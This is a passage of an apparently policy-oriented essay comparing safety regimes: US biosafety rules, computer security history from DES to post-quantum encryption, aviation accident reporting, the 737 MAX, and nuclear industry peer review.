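The Covid-19 pandemic moved the argument back towards accidents. It is still unknown whether the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, or spread from animals. A laboratory escape would be an accident with a foreign culprit, and American policy since the pandemic began has also linked accidents with foreign culprits.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a microbe new properties that make it more harmful. NIH responded by ending support for such work in countries of concern, including China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended the rest, according to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*. The order called for a permanent policy within 120 days, but the White House took more than fourteen months. The policy, the U.S. Government's *United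 States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20 and came out eight days later.

The policy bans federal money for research that could produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily, if the results could seriously harm society. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals might qualify. A single national body reviews the doubtful ones and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers said did not qualify. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Earlier policies relied more on lists of particular microbes, whereas this one covers any biological agent.

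Another part of the policy restricts research according to who does it, regardless of how dangerous it is. Federal agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, so even a study of a mild, well-understood infection would lose its federal funding if it took place in China. This is a security rule in a policy that people usually describe as a response to laboratory accidents. It may keep American money and skills out of risky foreign projects, but it will also give American scientists fewer opportunities to see how Chinese laboratories handle dangerous microbes. The reaction to the Cox Report had a similar effect for nuclear weapons.

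Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for stricter rules for years, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. About half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology would rather the government invest in safer facilities and better training than ban research that might help against the next outbreak, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

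The policy also gives funding agencies two different deadlines for issuing detailed guidance, 180 days in one place and 120 days in another, which would mean either January 2027 or November 2026. In late November, Harvard Medical School's list of such changes for its researchers still showed no guidance from NIH and described the suspended research as paused.

NIH is separately replacing the guidelines that came out of Asilomar. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend them from genetic engineering to all research with biohazards, including natural microbes, while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. Institutions that receive any NIH money would have to apply the rules to all their biohazard research, whoever funds it, and report every incident at the two highest biosafety levels (NIH, 2026). The draft deals with accidents much more directly than the July policy and has attracted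 far less political attention. The comment period ended in October, and NIH has not yet adopted the draft.

### Proposals for a single agency

Many specialists think the underlying problem is the one GAO described in 2007 and 2009. FAS's *Transforming American Biosecurity* observes that when the White House recognises a new biosafety or biosecurity problem, no agency has the authority to deal with it across government. Texas A&M University's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) proposes an independent regulator, separate from every agency that funds or conducts the research. Its models are the regulators of air travel, finance, chemical production and nuclear power, fields in which most of the work is preventing accidents. The proposal includes incident reporting without punishment, which Wedum tried at Detrick in the 1950s. NTI (2025) and the National Security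 Commission on Emerging Biotechnology also want an independent agency. Congress set up the commission largely out of concern about competition with China.

Congress has considered a narrower measure, the Risky Research Review Act, which would create a board with the power to block federal funding for risky projects. The body in the July policy only makes recommendations. The board would have an executive director, five scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025, according to Senator Rand Paul's office. PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act* lists it as on the Senate's calendar, still waiting for a vote. Like the July policy, the bill would not cover purely private research.

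David Gillum, a biosafety specialist who has proposed an agency of his own, criticises both the order and the bills in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He calls them rigid and reactive because they focus on approving proposals, while the risk keeps changing after work starts. Replying in *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, Anemone Franz (2026) agrees that the system needs reform but warns that growing politicisation could undermine any new framework before it is established. The argument over Covid's origins brought biosafety more public attention than ever before, but also made the subject partisan.

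Governments still tend to put money and staff into biosecurity when they fear an attack. The Trump administration cut back the government's biosecurity offices, then began reviving the work in 2026 because it feared AI could help people carry out biological attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* still urged the president to rebuild the White House's own biodefence capacity.

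## Computer security: attackers who test the defences

Criminals and spies try to break into large networks every day, and each detected break-in points to a real flaw. People who defend computers therefore get evidence about their precautions much faster than biosafety officers do. A biosafety officer can work for decades without seeing an escape that starts an epidemic, and so without learning whether the precautions against one are any good.

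Attacks give defenders incomplete evidence about their flaws, because an owner learns nothing from a spy who copies files unnoticed. Attackers also find only a few of the flaws that exist. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who did much to found the economics of information security, illustrated this in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) with an example along these lines. Suppose a program has a million flaws and a tester needs about 1,000 hours to find one. An attacker who works for 1,000 hours finds one flaw. A defender who tests for 100 million hours finds nearly 100,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is only about 10 percent.

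Attackers also have little use for faults that strike at random. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, but it sent information about new attack methods to all customers at once so they would have it quickly. Customers had installed the software because they feared attackers, and the same fear gave CrowdStrike a reason to skip the precaution of a staged release.

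### The Data Encryption Standard

A government that wants secure computers at home usually also wants to read other countries' messages. In the United States both jobs belong to the National Security Agency (NSA), and they came into conflict in the 1970s over the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES grew out of IBM's work for a bank's cash machines. The National Bureau of Standards wanted one cipher for the whole government and asked the NSA for help.

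According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency's staff disagreed about whether to help with a public cipher. A good one might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists whose messages the agency wanted to read. But the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting telephone calls by the American government and defence companies on a large scale, which was an argument for better protection at home. A clearly identified adversary thus helped persuade the agency to work on a cipher for civilian use.

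The NSA then tried to limit how much the cipher would hinder its intelligence gathering. It worked with IBM to strengthen DES against every attack except brute force, which means trying every possible key. It also asked IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 256 times as many 56-bit keys as 48-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Searching the same share of possible keys would have taken the machine about 13 minutes for a 48-bit key and about 20 months for a 64-bit key.

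The strengthening stayed secret for much longer than the key length did. Coppersmith (1994), one of IBM's designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the designers had known since 1974 about a method now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ. The same key encrypts both messages in a pair, so much of its effect cancels out in the comparison, and patterns in what remains can let the attacker work out the key.

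DES scrambles data in 16 rounds, using the same eight lookup tables in each. The designers chose the tables so that a given difference between two inputs would produce any particular difference between their outputs at most a quarter of the time. If an attacker's pattern has to pass through 20 tables, and the tables behave independently, it will hold at most (1/4)^20 of the time, or less than once in a trillion tries. When Coppersmith wrote, even the best version of the attack was impractical because the attacker needed to have more than 100 trillion messages of their choosing encrypted with the secret key.

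The two accounts differ on who deserves the credit. According to the NSA's history, the agency worked to strengthen the tables, while Coppersmith credits IBM's team and mentions that the NSA gave technical advice. In both accounts, the published cipher was stronger than outsiders could tell.

After talks with the NSA, IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design, since these would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. IBM's team kept it secret for 18 years, according to Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*. Biham and Shamir had meanwhile discovered it themselves. The silence made many academics suspect that the NSA had built a trap door into DES. As far as anyone knows, there was none, though the academics were right that the key was too short to last. The secrecy also left designers elsewhere unwarned.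 From 1988 cryptographers used related methods to break versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. FEAL might have been stronger if IBM had been free to publish.

### Limits on export

The NSA next tried to slow the spread of cryptography itself. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineering society to warn that papers for an upcoming conference might need government approval under the arms export rules. He didn't use NSA letterhead, but a journalist soon found out where he worked. The agency also proposed a law restricting publication, which made no progress in Congress. The agency settled for a voluntary review of papers, and the reviewers asked for very few changes.

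Restrictions on products lasted longer. In the mid-1990s most encryption with keys of more than 40 bits was still on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). A DES key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. Software companies that wanted foreign customers therefore built a weak mode into their web browsers and servers.

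The government lifted most of these limits in 2000, but much software still supported the weak mode. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could force some secure connections to use the old short keys. The NSA's public website was among the sites at risk. Limits meant to keep foreign messages readable had left Americans open to attack.

### Secret flaws and WannaCry

Intelligence agencies also collect flaws in other people's software and keep some of them secret. Officials argue that they need these flaws to spy on terrorists and hostile governments, that telling the supplier would end their access, and that rival states would not disclose flaws in return. The United States has a procedure in which several agencies weigh each flaw's value for spying against the danger to the public, and it published the rules in 2017. The NSA had earlier claimed to disclose more than 90 percent of the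 flaws it reviewed, but that figure does not indicate how dangerous the undisclosed flaws were.

Secrecy is easier to justify if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw. In 2017 RAND researchers studied more than 200 previously secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of a stockpile each year. At that rate, a flaw that an agency keeps for five years has about a 25 percent chance of becoming public. The rate might be low because, as in Anderson's example, two people searching a program with very many flaws will seldom find the same one. Other researchers have estimated much higher rates for some kinds of software.

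These estimates leave out theft. According to the *Washington Post*, the NSA used for more than five years a hacking tool that relied on a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. A month later WannaCry, a malicious program that locked people's files and demanded payment, used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted roughly a third of England's National Health Service trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The American government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

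Microsoft had released a patch in March, apparently after a warning from the NSA, but many of the victims had not installed it. Britain's National Audit Office concluded that the health service could have prevented the attack with basic precautions. So the NSA's secrecy was only partly responsible for the damage. But most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. If the NSA had reported the flaw several years earlier, many of these computers would probably have had the patch by 2017.

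### How attackers respond to better defences

The NSA's tool was valuable because so many people relied on Windows. Attackers study whatever their targets depend on, and they may study a new defence harder as more people adopt it. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds this into a model of an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. The probability of a break-in is

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)ds)]

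where a is the attacker's investment, d is the defender's, and q₀ is the probability when neither has invested. The attacker's investment makes attacks more potent, so h(a) rises from 1. It also helps the attacker get round defences, so their effectiveness, δ(a), falls. The last term, s, measures how much information the defender has to work with.

Suppose q₀ is 0.5, s is 1, δ(a) is 1/(1 + 2a), and h(a) at first rises by 0.5 for each unit the attacker invests. If the attacker has no AI, one unit of defence cuts the chance of a break-in from 50 to 33 percent. But because AI can now help the attacker get round that defence, the return on a small first investment in AI rises from about 0.13 to 0.33 per unit. With twenty units of defence, the chance of a break-in is under 5 percent and the return is about 0.10, lower than with no defence. A moderate defence can therefore encourage an attacker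 to invest in AI, while a very strong one discourages it.

Bono's main result is that spreading attention over many systems hurts a defender less when lessons from one system help protect the others. A defender who spreads a fixed amount of attention over ten systems is ten times worse off than with one, measured by how much an extra unit of attack achieves compared with an extra unit of defence. If what the defender learns on each system is half as useful on the others, the disadvantage falls to about 1.8 times, and if it is fully useful, the disadvantage disappears. Bono argues by analogy that organisations each spend too much on defences that mostly divert attackers to others, and too little on sharing warnings that would help everybody. This does not follow from the equations, but it matches a complaint that people in the field have made for decades.

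### A student's worm and a Russian intrusion

The CERT Coordination Center, the best-known institution for sharing warnings, began without a foreign enemy. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It copied itself far more often than he had intended and made perhaps 6,000 machines, possibly a tenth of the internet, too slow to use. Within weeks DARPA, the research agency that the US government had founded after Sputnik, paid for the center at Carnegie Mellon University. More than 35 years later, CERT still takes reports of flaws, contacts the suppliers, and normally publishes after 45 days whether or not they have a repair ready.

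The Cyber Safety Review Board was created in response to an intrusion by a foreign state. In 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a company whose software many government agencies used. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the board, modelled on the agency that investigates American plane crashes, with members from government and industry. The order required it to begin with SolarWinds, but its first report, in 2022, dealt with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and the board never investigated the SolarWinds intrusion.

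In 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's third report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), named the Chinese group but concentrated on Microsoft, which ran the email service. It concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred".

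The hackers used a stolen signing key to make digital passes that the service accepted as proof that a user had logged in. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but had put this off. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another fault allowed it to open company and government accounts. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, using detailed logs that were available only to customers who paid for a more expensive licence. Victims in Britain without that licence could not check what Microsoft told them about earlier activity. When the board finished its work, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

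The board also compared Microsoft with other cloud companies and found that they had controls Microsoft lacked. This is good evidence that the attackers' skill was not the whole explanation, since Microsoft's competitors were attractive targets for the same kinds of spies. Security companies have linked the group to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies, after which Google redesigned much of its internal security. Evidently, the victim of an attack can learn a great deal from it while the rest of the industry does not.

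The board recommended that Microsoft consider delaying new cloud features until it had substantially improved security. CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* pointed out that the board had no power to enforce this. But in May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, and the company tied part of its executives' pay to security.

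At the start of the second Trump administration in January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The department said it wanted to stop the misuse of resources and put national security first. The board was dismissed even though it had an active and clearly identified adversary: it was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, among the most serious cases of espionage in years.

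Comparing two institutions can't show that those created in response to an adversary are fragile. CERT belongs to a university and does technical work that rarely embarrasses a government, whereas the board was part of a department whose leaders could dismiss its members. That difference probably mattered more than the fact that CERT was created because of a student and the board because of a spy.

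### Who gets the blame

A company that has lost its customers' data has an interest in describing the thief as a foreign intelligence service with enormous resources. Anderson's work suggests asking instead who could have prevented the loss and who bore it. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), he found that most cash machine fraud came from banks' own blunders, although the designers had prepared for expert codebreakers. His 2001 paper compared American banks, which generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, with British banks, which found it easier to blame the customer. Anderson argued that British banks grew careless as a result and suffered a wave of fraud.

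Software suppliers have a similar incentive. A company that releases a product early can win the market, and its customers bear most of the losses from any later break-in. Microsoft charged extra for the logs that would reveal a break-in. After the 2023 intrusion, it agreed to give more customers access to them.

Attribution to a foreign state can affect who pays for the damage. The drug company Merck lost about $1.4 billion to NotPetya, a destructive program that spread in June 2017 partly through the same leaked NSA tool that WannaCry used. Governments blamed the Russian military, and Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies did not cover acts of war. New Jersey courts rejected that argument.

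Other cases suggest that a supplier cannot always escape blame by pointing to its attacker. The credit agency Equifax failed to install a security patch that had been available for about two months, and in 2017 hackers stole the records of some 147 million people. It agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million. American prosecutors did not charge four Chinese officers until 2020, so Equifax had no named attacker to blame when it settled. Microsoft did have one, but the board still blamed the company. In Britain, *Cyber chief*, published by the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026, predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years but also blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

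All these cases were large enough to attract courts or official investigators, but a small supplier may never have to explain which precautions it skipped. The telephone companies are a more worrying example because they are large and the public knows that the intruders were Chinese, yet the board never reported on what the companies could have done to keep them out. There is no good evidence that the government ended the inquiry to protect the companies, but ending it may have spared them much of the blame anyway.

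### Preparing for quantum computers

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve these problems quickly. Nobody had such a machine in 2016, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the agency that had adopted DES, started work on replacement encryption methods. GSMA's *Securing the future* counts 2026 as the project's tenth year.

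NIST had no real attackers to learn from, so it invited researchers from any country to propose ciphers and try to break each other's. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, one of the remaining candidates, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, before anyone depended on it. NIST also used the open process to win back trust. In 2014 it had dropped an existing standard for generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. NIST has since finished three post-quantum standards and expects to complete a backup in 2027, according to SecurityWeek.

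Adversaries still gave people a reason to hurry. A spy can store encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer exists, so a secret that must last twenty years needs quantum-resistant encryption twenty years before such a computer is built. The NSA believes foreign adversaries are already collecting such messages, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. Even so, the American government originally gave its agencies until 2035 to switch. An executive order in 2026 brought the date forward to 2030, as Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

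AI then made the existing encryption look less safe, even though no quantum computer had arrived. On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of the new standards. The attack did not break either standard in practice. On December 2 the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use, but it did not identify the encryption or explain the discoveries. Otto's article connected the warning to Anthropic's research. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the warning was about something else (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat.

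On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and its competitor OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), conflicting warnings had by then rattled financial markets.

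The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that they will not publish their methods. IBM and the NSA made a similar choice about differential cryptanalysis, but this time the public at least knows that a danger exists and what to replace. Publishing the details now could help criminals before most organisations have switched. Without those details, however, outsiders cannot judge how urgent the danger is and have to rely on the NSA, which also has an interest in reading foreign messages that still use the weaker encryption.

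The statement also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. If two companies could find weaknesses of this kind within a few months, RAND's 2017 estimate of low rediscovery rates may no longer be reliable, and keeping the methods secret may not give defenders much extra time.

Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had intended. They can do so because NIST began looking for replacements ten years earlier, when the danger was still theoretical. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, according to Whitehouse, and most people will get it through automatic updates. Older industrial and military equipment is harder to change, and the NSA has warned that some of what organisations are buying today may be impossible to secure later.

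## Safety work without an enemy: aviation, nuclear power and the ozone layer

Computer security teams keep learning about flaws from attackers. Airlines and reactor operators learn about theirs mostly from accidents, few of which involve an enemy, yet they have built some of the world's most effective safety regimes. Several things can take an adversary's place. Visible accidents attract attention and money. Liability makes a company pay for its own mistakes, and a shared reputation gives it a reason to worry about its competitors' mistakes too. A cheap remedy also helps, because people need less persuading to adopt it.

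### A collision over the Grand Canyon

On June 30, 1956, a TWA airliner and a United airliner left Los Angeles three minutes apart. The TWA crew asked to climb to 21,000 feet, and a controller refused because the United flight would be crossing at that height. The controller then allowed the crew to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, which still put them at 21,000 feet, under rules that left pilots to watch for other aircraft themselves. About 18 minutes before the aircraft were due to cross, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports showing both at the same height. The controller did not warn them, and the rules did not require a warning outside controlled airspace. The aircraft collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard.

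The danger of mid-air collisions was well known before the 1956 Grand Canyon accident, according to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*. The United States had eighty such collisions between 1950 and 1955, though none between two large airliners. A committee had recommended better navigation equipment in 1948, but budget cuts and a dispute over whether to adopt a civilian or a military system slowed the work. The two sides of the dispute compromised within about two months of the accident.

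Creating a new agency took longer. In May 1957 Edward Curtis, whom President Eisenhower had appointed to study the problem before the collision, recommended an independent aviation agency. Congress acted only after two more collisions in the spring of 1958, both between civilian and military aircraft. *Air Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, observes that it took several disasters for Congress to recognize the need. Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on August 23, 1958, creating the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), now the Federal Aviation Administration.

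President Eisenhower signed the law creating the FAA less than four weeks after he signed the one creating NASA. NASA's law came within ten months of Sputnik, whereas the FAA's came almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision, so having a rival probably sped Congress up. But safety was the FAA's main purpose from the start, and NASA had no independent safety body until after the Apollo fire. The Cold War also affected aviation. It put more military aircraft in the sky, and the armed forces' preference for their own navigation system had helped delay the civilian one.

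### Learning from crashes and near misses

Airlines wanted regulation long before 1956. According to the FAA's account of its history, industry leaders urged Congress to pass the first federal aviation law in 1926 because they thought flying would not reach its commercial potential without safety standards. Passengers who read about a crash may avoid every airline, so a careful company benefits when the government restrains a careless one.

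A 1938 law, passed after crashes had killed a famous football coach and a senator, created a separate board to investigate accidents. The job later moved between agencies and has belonged to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) since 1967. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot make rules or fine anyone. The FAA runs air traffic control and certifies aircraft, so the NTSB can criticise how those jobs are done without criticising its own work.

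Investigators still learned about many hazards only after people had died. In 1974 a TWA crew near Washington misunderstood a controller's instruction, descended too soon and hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, and NASA (2017) notes that the FAA also knew, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

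The FAA set up a reporting programme in response, then realised that pilots would not confess mistakes to an agency that could punish them. It asked NASA to run the programme instead, according to the FAA's *NASA Reporting*. Since April 1976, pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report hazards to NASA in confidence. Someone who reports within ten days gets limited immunity from FAA penalties, and the FAA may not ask NASA who they are. By the early 2000s NASA was receiving about 38,000 reports a year, according to NASA researcher Linda Connell in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

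The September 11 attacks gave aviation an adversary, and Connell writes that people then sent in more reports about security. NASA found these so sensitive that it proposed a separate system with stronger protections. Unlike a report of a confusing instruction, which is of little use to anyone but other pilots, a report of an unguarded door could also help a hijacker.

Aviation's death rate has fallen steadily for half a century. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports figures from Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra that include deliberate attacks as well as accidents:

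| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, roughly halving every decade. This is strong evidence that safety can keep improving without an enemy, though it does not show which measures were responsible. Barnett credits technology, training and the work of safety agencies. Technology cannot be the whole explanation, because airlines in the least safe group of countries fly many of the same types of aircraft as airlines in the safest group, yet the risk was 36.5 times as high.

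Learning from accidents also depends on governments investigating them and reporting what they find. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), found that only 63 percent of investigations into accidents from 2019 to 2023 had produced a report that met international obligations. In Africa, which has the highest accident rate, the figure was 19 percent. Poverty could explain both the accidents and the missing reports, but nobody can learn much from the accidents without the reports.

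Even good data may not be enough to prevent an accident. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found more than 15,000 close approaches between helicopters and airliners there in records covering about three years. The FAA had the information to see the danger but had not acted on it.

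### The 737 MAX

Competition with Airbus weakened the American safety regime, although nobody regards the European company as a threat to American lives. In 2011 Boeing decided to update the 737, a 1960s design, to avoid losing sales to Airbus's more efficient A320neo. The resulting 737 MAX had larger engines that affected its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on two aircraft, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

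*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the results of an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee. They found "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo, as summarized in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms, and Boeing concealed MCAS from pilots, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training, which gave it a reason to play down anything new.

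The FAA could have resisted, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the aircraft had met the regulations, which the committee's staff took as proof that the regulations were inadequate.

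This closely resembles the tradeoff in the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, with sales as the prize. A company can care intensely about winning without hating its competitor. Customers could not see this flaw when they ordered the aircraft.

After the crashes, regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months in the United States, and Boeing lost roughly $20 billion. The Justice Department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and made reforms. The trial judge, Reed O'Connor, said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Insurance Journal (2026), but that he had no authority to reject it. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld his decision in March and refused to rehear the case in May, as Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. Boeing's managers must have known that a crash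 would be expensive, but they apparently thought one unlikely, and even a very large penalty has little effect in that case.

### Reactor operators who inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. It released little radiation, but the whole American nuclear industry suffered. Mike Wallace, a former nuclear executive, counts 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence (Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*). High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed, but owners had good reason to fear that another accident anywhere would close all their plants.

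By Wallace's account, industry leaders formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within six months of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits a recommendation by a panel President Carter appointed. The panel did not report until the end of October, so the industry had probably started before receiving its recommendation. No law required the industry to create INPO.

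INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant. They look at how people run it, compare it with the best plants and return to see whether it has improved. INPO cannot fine an owner or shut a reactor, so it relies heavily on embarrassment. Once a year, in a closed session, it shows the industry's chief executives a ranking of their companies, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the owners "hostages of each other" and used the phrase as the title of his 1994 book about INPO.

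Insurance gives owners another reason to cooperate. Under American law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay. In a blog post about INPO, Devanney says that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, which explains why a voluntary body can in practice compel its members. Devanney also argues that the shared liability prompted INPO's creation, but this is less convincing because in 1979 each owner's share was only $5 million per reactor, far less than the cost of a shutdown.

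American utilities could also share safety knowledge more easily than Boeing and Airbus, because most sold electricity in protected local territories. A company that taught another to run its reactor safely did not lose customers. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore oil. Oil companies compete for the same leases and contracts, which makes it harder for them to share what they know.

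The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread the same fear worldwide in 1986. On May 15, 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall opened, operators met in Moscow to sign the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They came from 31 countries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NUCLEAR EXPERTS UNITE TO PREVENT FUTURE ACCIDENTS* (1989). WANO borrowed many of its methods from INPO and set up regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. An international team carried out WANO's first peer review in 1992 at the Paks plant in Hungary, according to the association.

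American and Russian weapons scientists did not begin joint work on warhead safety until that same year. Power companies could start earlier partly because operating a reactor safely reveals little about making a bomb. It also helped that relations had improved a great deal by 1989. Soviet operators might not have been allowed to join such a body in 1983, however much they feared an accident.

### What confidentiality conceals

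INPO and WANO keep their inspection reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly. In 1984 a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, for the INPO reports it held. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them. People who live near a reactor therefore cannot find out how the industry rates it.

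The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shares its lessons among its members, so outsiders have to trust that the members act on them. Confidentiality can be less restrictive than this, as in NASA's aviation programme, which removes names and identifying details from reports and then puts them in a public database.

That would matter less if the public regulator were strict. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, accuses the commission of letting serious problems fester for nearly twenty years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that enforcement grew stronger after 1979 and that a Republican Congress attacked it in the 1990s. Both come from critics of the industry, but a 2002 discovery at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio gives them some support. Workers there found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in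 the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. Inspectors from both INPO and the commission had missed the damage.

The Fukushima accident in Japan was a larger failure. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, a member of WANO, calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres there, but thought the estimate too speculative to act on. In March 2011 a wave of about that height flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how staff operated a plant and paid much less attention to whether its design could withstand such a wave. WANO broadened its reviews after the accident.

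Fear of an enemy might have helped at Fukushima. After September 11, the American regulator ordered plants to prepare for an attack that destroyed their normal cooling and power, for example by keeping portable pumps. It described the measures to Japanese officials, who did not pass them on to operators. A Japanese parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had adopted them, so measures designed for an attack might also have protected people from a natural disaster. Secrecy probably limited the benefit, because the American order was confidential and not freely available to engineers elsewhere.

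### The ozone treaty

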